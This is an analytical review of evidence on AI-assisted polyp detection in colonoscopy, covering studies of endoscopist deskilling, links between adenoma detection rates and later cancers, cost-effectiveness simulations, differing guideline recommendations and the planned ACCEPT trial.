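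*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the Japanese team's rates as 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers. These percentages don't fit the number of patients. The unassisted group had 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers, or 3.4 and 1.3 per 100 patients, and the assisted group had 72 and 16, or 3.1 and 0.7 per 100. The published percentages may be shares of all lesions found, in which case finding more small adenomas with the software would by itself lower the assisted group's percentages.

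Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. The difference in cancers remains, but the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and a box elsewhere on the screen is unlikely to make an endoscopist overlook many of that size. More plausibly, as the Japanese team suggests, the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching didn't capture. Such differences would also make the comparison of ADR between the groups less reliable than the matching suggests.

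### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports detection by 13 endoscopists before they had used CADe, while they used GI Genius, and after the investigators took it away. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000.

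The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality register uses this rate instead of ADR because it doesn't depend on a pathologist's report.

| Endoscopists | Before | With GI Genius | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
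| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The less experienced group's detection improved significantly while they had the software (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced group's did not. After the software was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its level before the software was introduced.

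If all seven less experienced endoscopists had gone back to their original detection rates after the system was removed, the group's rate would have been 35.8%, close to the 36.3% observed. Three of the seven, who had started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase, so the better detectors did most of the colonoscopies. The 36.3% therefore overstates how much of their gain the group kept, putting it at more than half. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for this uneven distribution of colonoscopies.

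Individually, all seven endoscopists had a higher detection rate with the software than before it or after its removal. General practice can't easily explain a rate that rises and then falls, so the software probably helped them, but only while it was on.

The study can't exclude a modest lasting effect in either direction. For less experienced endoscopists, the interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 7. They also gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. For experienced endoscopists, the interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2, which narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study.

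A more serious limitation is that the outcome excludes polyps under 5 mm. Most of the additional adenomas found with CADe are that small, so reliance on the software might reduce detection of these first. Pedersen and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that larger polyps matter more to patients. This choice makes the result more useful to patients but a weaker test of the Polish finding.

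### Trainees who learned with the software

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a teaching effect. At one Polish centre, three endoscopists trained with ENDO-AID and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The investigators then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies after training.

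Trainees who had learned with the software had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for those who had learned without it. Their detection rates for sessile lesions were 12.5% and 7.1%, respectively. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the first group to inspect the bowel more closely. That group also took about a minute longer to withdraw the colonoscope, although 38% of the withdrawal times were missing.

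The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent. But the study compared two groups of only three endoscopists each, who were not randomly assigned and had various mentors. If endoscopists' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty even if training had no effect. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be due to which endoscopists happened to be in each group.

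### Why the studies disagree

| Study | When endoscopists worked unassisted | Comparison | Result without the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, while using the software on others | The same centres before introduction | ADR 6.0 points lower |
| Okumura and colleagues | In some rooms, while using the software in others | Fixed limits for performance over three years | No decline |
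| Pedersen and colleagues | After removal | The same endoscopists before any use | No significant change in polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | After training | Endoscopists trained without the software | ADR 5.3 points higher |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish endoscopists alternated between assisted and unassisted days, while the Norwegian endoscopists in their own study had stopped using the software altogether. Any loss in performance might therefore fade after the software is removed. This would make it a problem of attention more than of skill, and a hospital could largely avoid it by never switching the software off.

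That explanation fits the Polish and Norwegian results, but not the Japanese ones. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between assisted and unassisted work, for much longer, apparently without a decline. They may have recovered from an early decline, or the analysis may not have been sensitive enough to detect one. The simplest explanation is that chance and differences in the patients caused some or all of the Polish decline.

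Yuichi Mori is an author of the Polish and Norwegian studies and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* fairly calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. None of these studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without the software.

### Whether exposure lowers the control arms of trials

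Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that many randomised trials could have exaggerated the software's benefit. In most of these trials, the same endoscopists examine patients in both arms. If using the software makes them worse at colonoscopy without it, the control arm no longer represents ordinary colonoscopy.

Their own figures show how this could happen:

| Polish colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|
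| Before the software arrived | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 25.3% |

A trial that started after the system was introduced would compare the assisted rate of 25.3% with the unassisted rate of 22.4% and report a gain of about 3 points. But the assisted rate is also about 3 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the introduction. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these figures illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it.

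If the argument were right, it could explain most or all of the measured benefit of assistance. In the largest pooled analysis, ADR was 44.7% with assistance and 36.7% without it. If exposure had lowered the unassisted rate by 6 points, as in Poland, the true gain would be 2 points instead of 8. If exposure had lowered it by about a fifth, the same proportion as in Poland, the rate before exposure would have been nearly 47%, and assistance would have made detection slightly worse.

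Zhou points out that testing this requires checking, for each trial, whether the endoscopists in the control arm had used the software. The first Sichuan trial began in 2017, before any such product was on the market, so its endoscopists were almost certainly new to it. ADR in that trial was 8.8 points higher with assistance. But the endoscopists used the software on about half of their patients during the trial, so even they could have begun to rely on it.

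A better check is to compare control arms with the same endoscopists' earlier performance. In the Italian trial of GI Genius, ADR in the control arm was above the rate previously recorded at one of the centres. In AI-SEE, the American community trial, it was at the top of the range of the endoscopists' earlier rates. These comparisons are imprecise because the patients may have differed, but neither suggests that ADR in the control arms had fallen. Investigators could test this further by comparing control patients from the beginning and end of a trial.

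Some gains are also too large for a fall of this size to explain. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a difference of 12.5 points between the arms of a Danish trial, about twice the Polish fall.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which had 97 control facilities without the software. Exposure can't have lowered detection at these facilities unless some of their endoscopists also worked at a facility with the software. ADR was nearly stable at the control facilities and rose above its pre-exposure level at the facilities with the software. The gain was close to the average in randomised trials with a similarly high ADR in the control arm. If exposure had lowered ADR in those control arms by several points, the trials should have shown clearly larger gains.

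Another comparison, from Norway, used a baseline from before the endoscopists' first exposure to the software. The share of patients found to have polyps of 5 mm or more rose by 7.6 percentage points in the less experienced group, while the experienced group showed no gain. Because the baseline came before any use of the software, a lowered control rate can't explain the less experienced group's gain.

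At Stanford, ADR in units without the software fell by 4.9 points over a few months, nearly as much as in Poland, so it is easy to read too much into a single fall. Lowered ADR in control arms may still exaggerate the software's benefit in some trials, but it can't explain the whole gain.

### What a randomised crossover study would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would spend one period using the software regularly and another without it, in random order. Comparing each endoscopist's results across the two periods removes stable differences in skill. Having the group that starts with the software and the group that starts without it work at the same time removes the effects of season, policy and waiting lists.

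A crossover trial usually assumes that the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins. That assumption may not hold here, because endoscopists who start with the software may carry a new skill or a bad habit into the period without it, and whether they do is part of what the trial is testing. The main comparison should therefore come from the first period, when half of the endoscopists have not yet used the software. The second period can then show whether any change reverses.

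During the trial's months of regular use, researchers would need to switch the software off on randomly chosen days to repeat the Polish measurement. They would also need to measure unassisted detection for several months after removing the software, as in Norway. Staff would have to assign patients to days without knowing whether the software would be on, so that they couldn't steer particular patients towards it. Recording adenomas of every size, sessile serrated lesions and withdrawal time would help to show whether endoscopists had stopped noticing small lesions or had started to rush.

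By the formula used earlier, a trial would need about 810 unassisted colonoscopies in each group to detect a fall in ADR from 28% to 22%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall to 25%. The number of endoscopists matters just as much. If endoscopists' individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a first-period comparison of two groups of 20 endoscopists would have a margin of error of about 5 points even with unlimited patients. A trial with 19 endoscopists in total, as in Poland, could miss a loss that hospitals would want to know about.

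Poland's suspension of screening was due to last until December 2022, so the same four centres could run an easier check in the meantime by reporting their unassisted ADR from after screening resumed. If that rate returned to about 28% while endoscopists were still using the software on other days, the change in patients would be the most likely cause of the fall.

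## Whether finding more adenomas prevents cancer, and what guidelines advise

Endoscopists with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Nobody knows whether raising the rate with computer-aided detection (CADe) also prevents cancer, because none of the 44 randomised trials in the main pooled analysis counted later cancers. A simulation based on the older evidence suggests that the software would prevent about one cancer for every 900 people over ten years, but the margin of error includes no benefit. Guideline panels using that simulation and the same trials have variously recommended the software, recommended against it and made no recommendation either way.

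### Detection rates and later cancers

Post-colonoscopy cancer, which many papers call interval cancer, is bowel cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy that found none. An early study from the Polish screening programme linked it to ADR. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that in this study, patients of endoscopists with an ADR below 11% had almost 11 times the risk of patients whose endoscopists reached 20%. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 87, because the study had only 42 cancers.

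Much firmer numbers came from California. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, followed the patients of 136 gastroenterologists in one large health organisation for up to ten years and identified 712 post-colonoscopy cancers. They divided the gastroenterologists into five groups by ADR:

| ADR of the gastroenterologist | Cancers per 10,000 person-years | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
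|---|---|---|
| 7.4–19.1% | 9.8 | 1 (reference) |
| 19.1–23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70–1.23) |
| 23.9–28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68–1.06) |
| 28.4–33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54–0.91) |
| 33.5–52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39–0.69) |

A person-year is one person followed for one year. The hazard ratio compares each group's cancer rate with the lowest group's, adjusted for the patients' age, sex, other illnesses and reason for the colonoscopy.

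Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal cancer. If each point gained through CADe lowered cancer risk by 3%, the reductions would compound to 22% fewer post-colonoscopy cancers for the 8-point gain in the pooled trials, and 14% fewer for the 5-point gain in American veterans' hospitals.

But the Californian figures compare different doctors, and a doctor who finds more adenomas may be better at other things. Corley and colleagues note that doctors with low ADRs may also remove polyps less completely, leaving tissue that can turn malignant. They also couldn't adjust for how clean the bowel was.

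*Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it tracked changes in the individual ADRs of 294 Polish endoscopists who received annual feedback. Patients of endoscopists whose ADR increased had a 37% lower risk of post-colonoscopy cancer (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.88) and half the risk of dying from it (0.50, 0.27 to 0.95). The investigators sorted the annual rates into five bands and counted anyone who stayed in the top band as having improved, so part of the difference reflects consistently high ADRs rather than improvement.

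Hospitals show the same pattern. AJMC's *High Adenoma Detection Rates Linked to Lower CRC Rates, Worse Survival* (2025) reports that, in a screening programme based on the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), high-ADR hospitals had fewer post-colonoscopy cancers and fewer deaths from them. Patients who did get these cancers had worse survival than those at low-ADR hospitals, possibly because careful examinations had removed most of the slow-growing lesions, so that fast-growing cancers made up more of the remainder.

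### Whether the benefit levels off

Many hospitals that buy CADe already have a high ADR, so it matters whether further gains still prevent cancer. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 people screened by 789 Polish physicians for a median of 10.2 years, during which 1,873 developed bowel cancer. They used a method that looks for points where a trend changes slope, and found one at an ADR of 26%. They then compared physicians who improved with physicians who didn't:

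| Physician's ADR at the start | Cancers per 100,000 person-years, ADR improved | ADR not improved | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 31.8 | 40.7 | −8.9 (−12.7 to −5.1) |
| Above 26% | 23.4 | 22.5 | +0.9 (−6.5 to 8.3) |

Among physicians whose adenoma detection rate was initially low, improvement was associated with 22% fewer cancers, or about one fewer per 1,100 patients over ten years, but there was no visible difference among those who started above 26%.

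The second result is much less certain than the first. About 73% of the physicians started below 26%, according to Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025), and the widths of the confidence intervals imply only about 160 cancers in the upper group, compared with nearly 1,400 in the lower one. The upper group's interval extends to a 29% fall in cancers. At the Californian rate of 3% per point, a 5-point improvement would reduce cancers by 14%, which is well within that interval. Like the 2017 study, this one counted physicians who stayed in the highest band as improvers.

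Other data suggest that the benefit continues as ADR rises. Corley and colleagues found no threshold, and risk in their study was lowest among patients of doctors with an ADR above 33.5%. The Hospitalist reports on another cohort of people whose colonoscopy had found nothing, and there too the benefit extended over a broad range of ADRs. Deaths from post-colonoscopy cancer were rarer among patients of doctors with higher ADRs (0.05 compared with 0.22 per 10,000 person-years), a difference of only about one death per 8,000 people over seven years.

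The Polish threshold of 26% wouldn't apply unchanged elsewhere. The Polish patients had an average age of 57 and 60% were women, so they had fewer adenomas to find than the older men in American veterans' hospitals, where ADR was already 51% before the software was introduced. Official targets also differ. European societies ask for an ADR of at least 25%, while American societies raised their target to 35%. The Czech review links this increase to cancer risk continuing to fall at higher ADRs.

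### Why extra tiny adenomas may prevent few cancers

Even if the benefit of a higher ADR never levels off, it may depend on how an endoscopist achieves that ADR. Clinical experts advising NICE pointed out that the cohort studies predate the software. In their view, endoscopists in those studies probably raised their ADR through better technique, which, unlike CADe, exposes more of the bowel lining.

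The small size of the extra adenomas doesn't by itself rule out a benefit in preventing cancer. Most adenomas are small, so the endoscopists with high detection rates in California and Poland must also have found mostly small ones. Their patients presumably did better because the habits that turn up small adenomas, such as rinsing thoroughly and looking behind folds, also turn up dangerous ones. Finding tiny adenomas was therefore partly a sign of a good examination in those studies, whereas CADe can help an endoscopist find more of them while the rest of the examination stays the same.

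In Spada and colleagues' Italian trial of GI Genius, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose. If cancers fell with rising ADR at the rate observed in California, this increase would mean 21% fewer cancers. However, detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

One of NICE's experts said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. The pooled trials found 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, or 2,200 per 10,000. If all of them were that small, removing them would prevent about 2 cancers per 10,000 people at most. The simulation behind the 2025 guidelines predicts that 11 would be prevented. The other 9 would have to come from larger or advanced adenomas, but the trials found only about 100 more advanced adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies, a gain that could be due to chance. The 0.1% is one expert's figure and has no stated time period, so this calculation is not conclusive,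 but it does show that the predicted benefit depends heavily on larger or advanced adenomas, for which the evidence is weakest.

### A simulation in which the software saves money

*Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy* (Areia, Mori and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100,000 Americans from age 50 to 100. Each year a person could develop an adenoma, have a low-risk adenoma become high-risk, or move through the stages of cancer. Colonoscopy took place every ten years until age 80, and 60% of people took part.

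The results depend on these assumptions:

- CADe raises ADR from 28% to 40%, a relative gain of 44% taken from the trials available by 2020.
- It raises detection of high-risk adenomas by the same proportion as low-risk ones.
- Cancer risk falls in a straight line as ADR rises, with no threshold.
- The software costs $19 per colonoscopy, based on 1,000 colonoscopies a year for five years.

Bowel cancers fell from 3,327 per 100,000 people with ordinary screening to 3,049 with assisted screening, a relative reduction of 8.4%. Deaths fell from 1,227 to 1,142. Screening cost $77 more per person, but cancer treatment cost $134 less, for a net saving of $57. Scaled to the United States, these differences came to 7,194 fewer cancers, 2,089 fewer deaths and a saving of $290 million a year.

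When everyone in the simulation attended screening, the software cut cancers by 29%. The Californian rate, a 3% reduction for each one-point rise in ADR, compounds to 31% over a 12-point rise, so the simulation's result mostly reflects the assumption that went into it.

Two of the assumptions now look too generous. The relative gain in ADR has halved since 2021 as larger trials have reported, and the Spanish trial of more than 3,000 people found practically no gain in advanced lesions. Areia and colleagues tested a version in which the software found no more high-risk adenomas than ordinary colonoscopy, and the software still saved $22 per person. But if it prevented half as much cancer and still added $77 to the cost of screening, the saving of $57 would become an extra cost of $10. Public bodies funded the work, though several investigators had ties to companies that make such systems.

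### The simulation behind the 2025 guidelines

A newer simulation followed people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a colonoscopy and assumed that everyone attended. It took its link between ADR and cancer from the Polish data of Pilonis and colleagues. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the European position statement, gives the results:

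| Outcome per 10,000 people over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | −11 (−35 to 17) |
| Post-colonoscopy cancers | 34 | 23 | −11 (−22 to 12) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | −2 (−10 to 18) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | +635 (582 to 688) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | +1 (−9 to 11) |
| Perforation of the bowel | 1 | 1 | 0 |

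The statement's text swaps the two death figures, but its table and its stated difference of 2 fewer deaths match the version here.

Post-colonoscopy cancers fall by about a third in this simulation, more than the 22% expected from an 8-point gain at the Californian rate, so the simulation's estimate of the software's benefit is not conservative. The benefit is small in absolute terms because few people develop bowel cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy.

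The two simulations also differ less than their headline results suggest. Areia and colleagues found a reduction equivalent to 28 cancers per 10,000 people over a period of up to 50 years, with repeated colonoscopies, compared with 11 per 10,000 over ten years here. Their reduction looks much larger when expressed as a national total. The ten-year limit may also miss some of the benefit, since a small adenoma can take longer than that to become a cancer.

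The predicted benefit is even smaller for people who have a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk* gives their ten-year cancer risk as 5.82% without the software and 5.77% with it, or 5 fewer cancers per 10,000 people. Many of them probably already have cancer, and endoscopists find most of those cancers with or without the software.

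### More follow-up colonoscopies, and their cost

In the guideline simulation, about 58 more people need follow-up colonoscopies for every cancer prevented. They have to repeat the bowel preparation, and they take up appointments that other patients could use. Endoscopists also remove more harmless polyps, which pathologists usually have to examine. Some of the extra adenomas are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble in the patient's lifetime.

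The amount of extra follow-up depends on local rules. In the main scenario of Areia and colleagues, people with one or two non-advanced adenomas returned for screening after ten years. With computer-aided detection, follow-up colonoscopies rose from 4,123 to 4,706 per 100,000 people in the first decade but fell from 13,402 to 12,406 over a lifetime, because earlier removal left fewer high-risk adenomas to find later. A hospital that calls people back early for a single tiny adenoma would have much more work for the same benefit.

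NICE's reviewers estimated costs for nine products in the English health service. All nine appeared cost-effective, and eight were cheaper and more effective than ordinary colonoscopy. But the differences were tiny, and each product had about a 50% probability of being cost-effective at NICE's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of life in full health. Some committee members noted that even minor changes to the assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

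That analysis left out follow-up colonoscopies triggered by finding several polyps, so it understates the cost of using the software. But it also left out sessile serrated lesions and assumed that every later colonoscopy would be unassisted, both of which could understate the benefit. For products without separate figures on advanced adenomas, the reviewers applied the overall gain in ADR to high-risk adenomas, which probably overstates the benefit considerably.

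### The records study that found 47% fewer cancers

In May 2026, investigators presented what looks like direct evidence that the software prevents cancer. They used TriNetX, a network of electronic health records, to compare colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, which they called the AI era. Each group had more than 1.5 million matched patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 0.21% of the earlier group and 0.11% of the later group were diagnosed with bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after the colonoscopy. The investigators concluded that use of artificial intelligence was associated with nearly 50% fewer post-colonoscopy cancers.

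The study can't support that conclusion. The investigators grouped patients by date, and the published summary includes no data on whether endoscopists used CADe in any particular colonoscopy. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as equipment or record-keeping, could have affected the result.

Follow-up time is an even bigger problem. Nobody examined after about May 2023 could have completed 36 months by the time of the conference, and people examined in late 2025 had barely reached 6 months. If colonoscopies and cancers were spread evenly over time and the data ran to the end of 2025, the investigators would have observed only 56% of the later group's 6-to-36-month window, and the cancer risk would look 44% lower even if the true risk had not changed. Unless they corrected for this, missing follow-up could account for nearly all of the 47% reduction.

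The study's detection rates are another reason for caution. Its ADR was 1.8% in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, whereas the control arms of the pooled trials averaged 37%. The records evidently missed most adenomas, and better coding could easily have doubled such a low ADR. In the trials, CADe raised ADR by only about a fifth.

The timing of the cancers doesn't fit the claim well either. Corley and colleagues presume that cancers diagnosed within the first few years were already present at the colonoscopy or grew unusually fast. Removing more tiny adenomas would do little to prevent these cancers.

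### How guideline panels read the same evidence

| Body | Date | Position on CADe |
|---|---|---|
| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | 2025 | No recommendation |
| BMJ panel | March 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use |
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | March 2025 | Weak recommendation for use in screening and follow-up |
| NICE, England | March 2026 | Six products allowed for four years while evidence is collected |

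The first three panels used the same review of the trials and the same ten-year simulation, and they had some members in common. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA guideline, is also an author of the BMJ guideline. Konstantinos Triantafyllou is an author of both the BMJ guideline and the European statement, which came out on the same day.

The AGA panel judged the evidence on cancers and deaths to be of very low certainty. In *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan), the panel weighed 11 fewer cancers and 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people against 635 more people in follow-up, plus the cost, and could not decide whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It gave some weight to the higher adenoma detection rate (ADR), which AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls "an important surrogate outcome". Sultan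 told The Hospitalist (2025) that the panel was uncertain how a higher ADR translates into fewer cancers, because the simulation had to rely on many assumptions.

Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* why the BMJ panel advised against routine use of computer-aided detection. The panel, which included three patient partners, considered what an individual patient would want and left costs to health systems for a later update. It judged from the simulation that detection software had little to no effect on cancer or deaths, while the extra colonoscopies were likely to burden many people. The panel accepted that patients would differ, and that individual decisions may be appropriate where a hospital already has the software.

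The European panel weighed almost the same considerations, and 13 of its 19 members voted in favour of the software. The majority reasoned that someone who has already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept more follow-up for even a small chance of avoiding cancer. The minority thought the benefit too small to justify the overdiagnosis and the extra colonoscopies. Members with financial interests in CADe products couldn't vote. The recommendation doesn't cover people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms.

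Larry Kim, a gastroenterologist who commented on the AGA guideline for The Hospitalist, concluded that when the benefit is uncertain, "underlying values are critical". His group has used GI Genius at its affiliated hospitals but has chosen not to install it at its endoscopy centres.

Kim's explanation is correct but incomplete, because the values in question are those of patients, and neither the BMJ panel nor the European panel had measured them. The BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients think about CADe, so it inferred their preferences. The European panel took the same approach and inferred the opposite. Researchers could measure these preferences quite cheaply by showing people the simulation's numbers before a colonoscopy and asking which examination they would choose.

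Supporters of adoption reply that waiting for proof could also do harm if the link between ADR and cancer holds. Jason Dominitz, who led the study in American veterans' hospitals, accepts that nobody knows for certain whether finding more adenomas will mean fewer cancers, but he told GI & Hepatology News that earlier research gives good reason to think it might. He answers the objection that CADe mostly finds small polyps by saying that other research shows a gain in advanced ones too. This is the weak point in his argument, because the trials show little or no gain in advanced polyps.

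Another argument is that the software will improve. Sultan thinks later versions may do better with flat serrated lesions and more clinically important polyps. The AGA tells clinicians they needn't feel obliged to use CADe but encourages them to start as the systems get better. It planned to update its guideline within one to two years.

NICE chose a middle course by allowing English hospitals to use CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO for four years. During that time, the companies must collect data on ADR by polyp type and size, post-colonoscopy cancers and changes in patients' follow-up. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't. It wants more research before hospitals use four other products, or use any of the systems in people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome. This approach is useful because hospitals that adopt the software also help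 to find out whether it works. Four years is a short time for counting cancers, but NICE's experts said that researchers studying one of the products are already counting them.

### ACCEPT and the size of trial it takes

Only a very large trial can show directly whether CADe prevents cancer. NordICC, a trial of screening colonoscopy, gives an idea of the scale. It included 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, who were either invited to a single screening colonoscopy or not offered screening. In the latest results, reported in AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, 1.46% of those invited had developed bowel cancer after 13 years, compared with 1.80% of the others. Bowel cancer had killed 0.41% of those invited and 0.47% of the others, a difference that could still be due to chance.

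NordICC compared inviting people to have a colonoscopy with not inviting them, and only 42% of those invited had one. A CADe trial compares one colonoscopy with a slightly better one, so the difference to detect is much smaller. By the formula used earlier for detection rates, a trial would need about 98,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000 in the guideline simulation. It would need about 550,000 in each arm to detect the simulated fall in deaths from 15 to 13 per 10,000.

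The ACCEPT trial is planned on roughly the first of these scales, with about 220,000 people in European and Japanese screening programmes assigned to colonoscopy with or without CADe. Its short-term outcomes are detection of adenomas and of advanced adenomas, and its long-term outcomes are bowel cancer and deaths from it. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, the project's report to the European Union, describes a pilot in Poland with more than 1,000 participants and a blinded interim analysis in September 2022 that supported going ahead.

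The same report says that the trial could show an absolute reduction in bowel cancer of around 5%. That figure seems to come from misreading the simulation by Areia and colleagues, in which screening prevented 44.2% of cancers without the software and 48.9% with it. Adding the software reduced people's absolute risk of cancer by about 0.3 percentage points.

If the guideline simulation is right, ACCEPT is large enough to detect a fall in cancers but far too small to detect a fall in deaths. It could also miss the fall in cancers if many participants are referred after a positive stool test, because the simulated benefit in that group is small. Counting only cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy would make a fall easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 34 to 23 per 10,000 would take only about 37,000 people in each arm, although some of that fall could come from finding existing cancers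 sooner rather than preventing them. ACCEPT will also overstate the benefit if working with CADe makes endoscopists perform worse without it, as may have happened at four of its Polish centres.

Recruitment began in Poland in November 2021 and has spread to Spain, Italy, Denmark, Sweden and Japan. The University of Oslo, which coordinates the project, announced the 10,000th participant in April 2024 and said that numbers were growing exponentially as new hospitals joined. At the average pace of those first 29 months, recruiting the remaining 210,000 people would take about 50 years.
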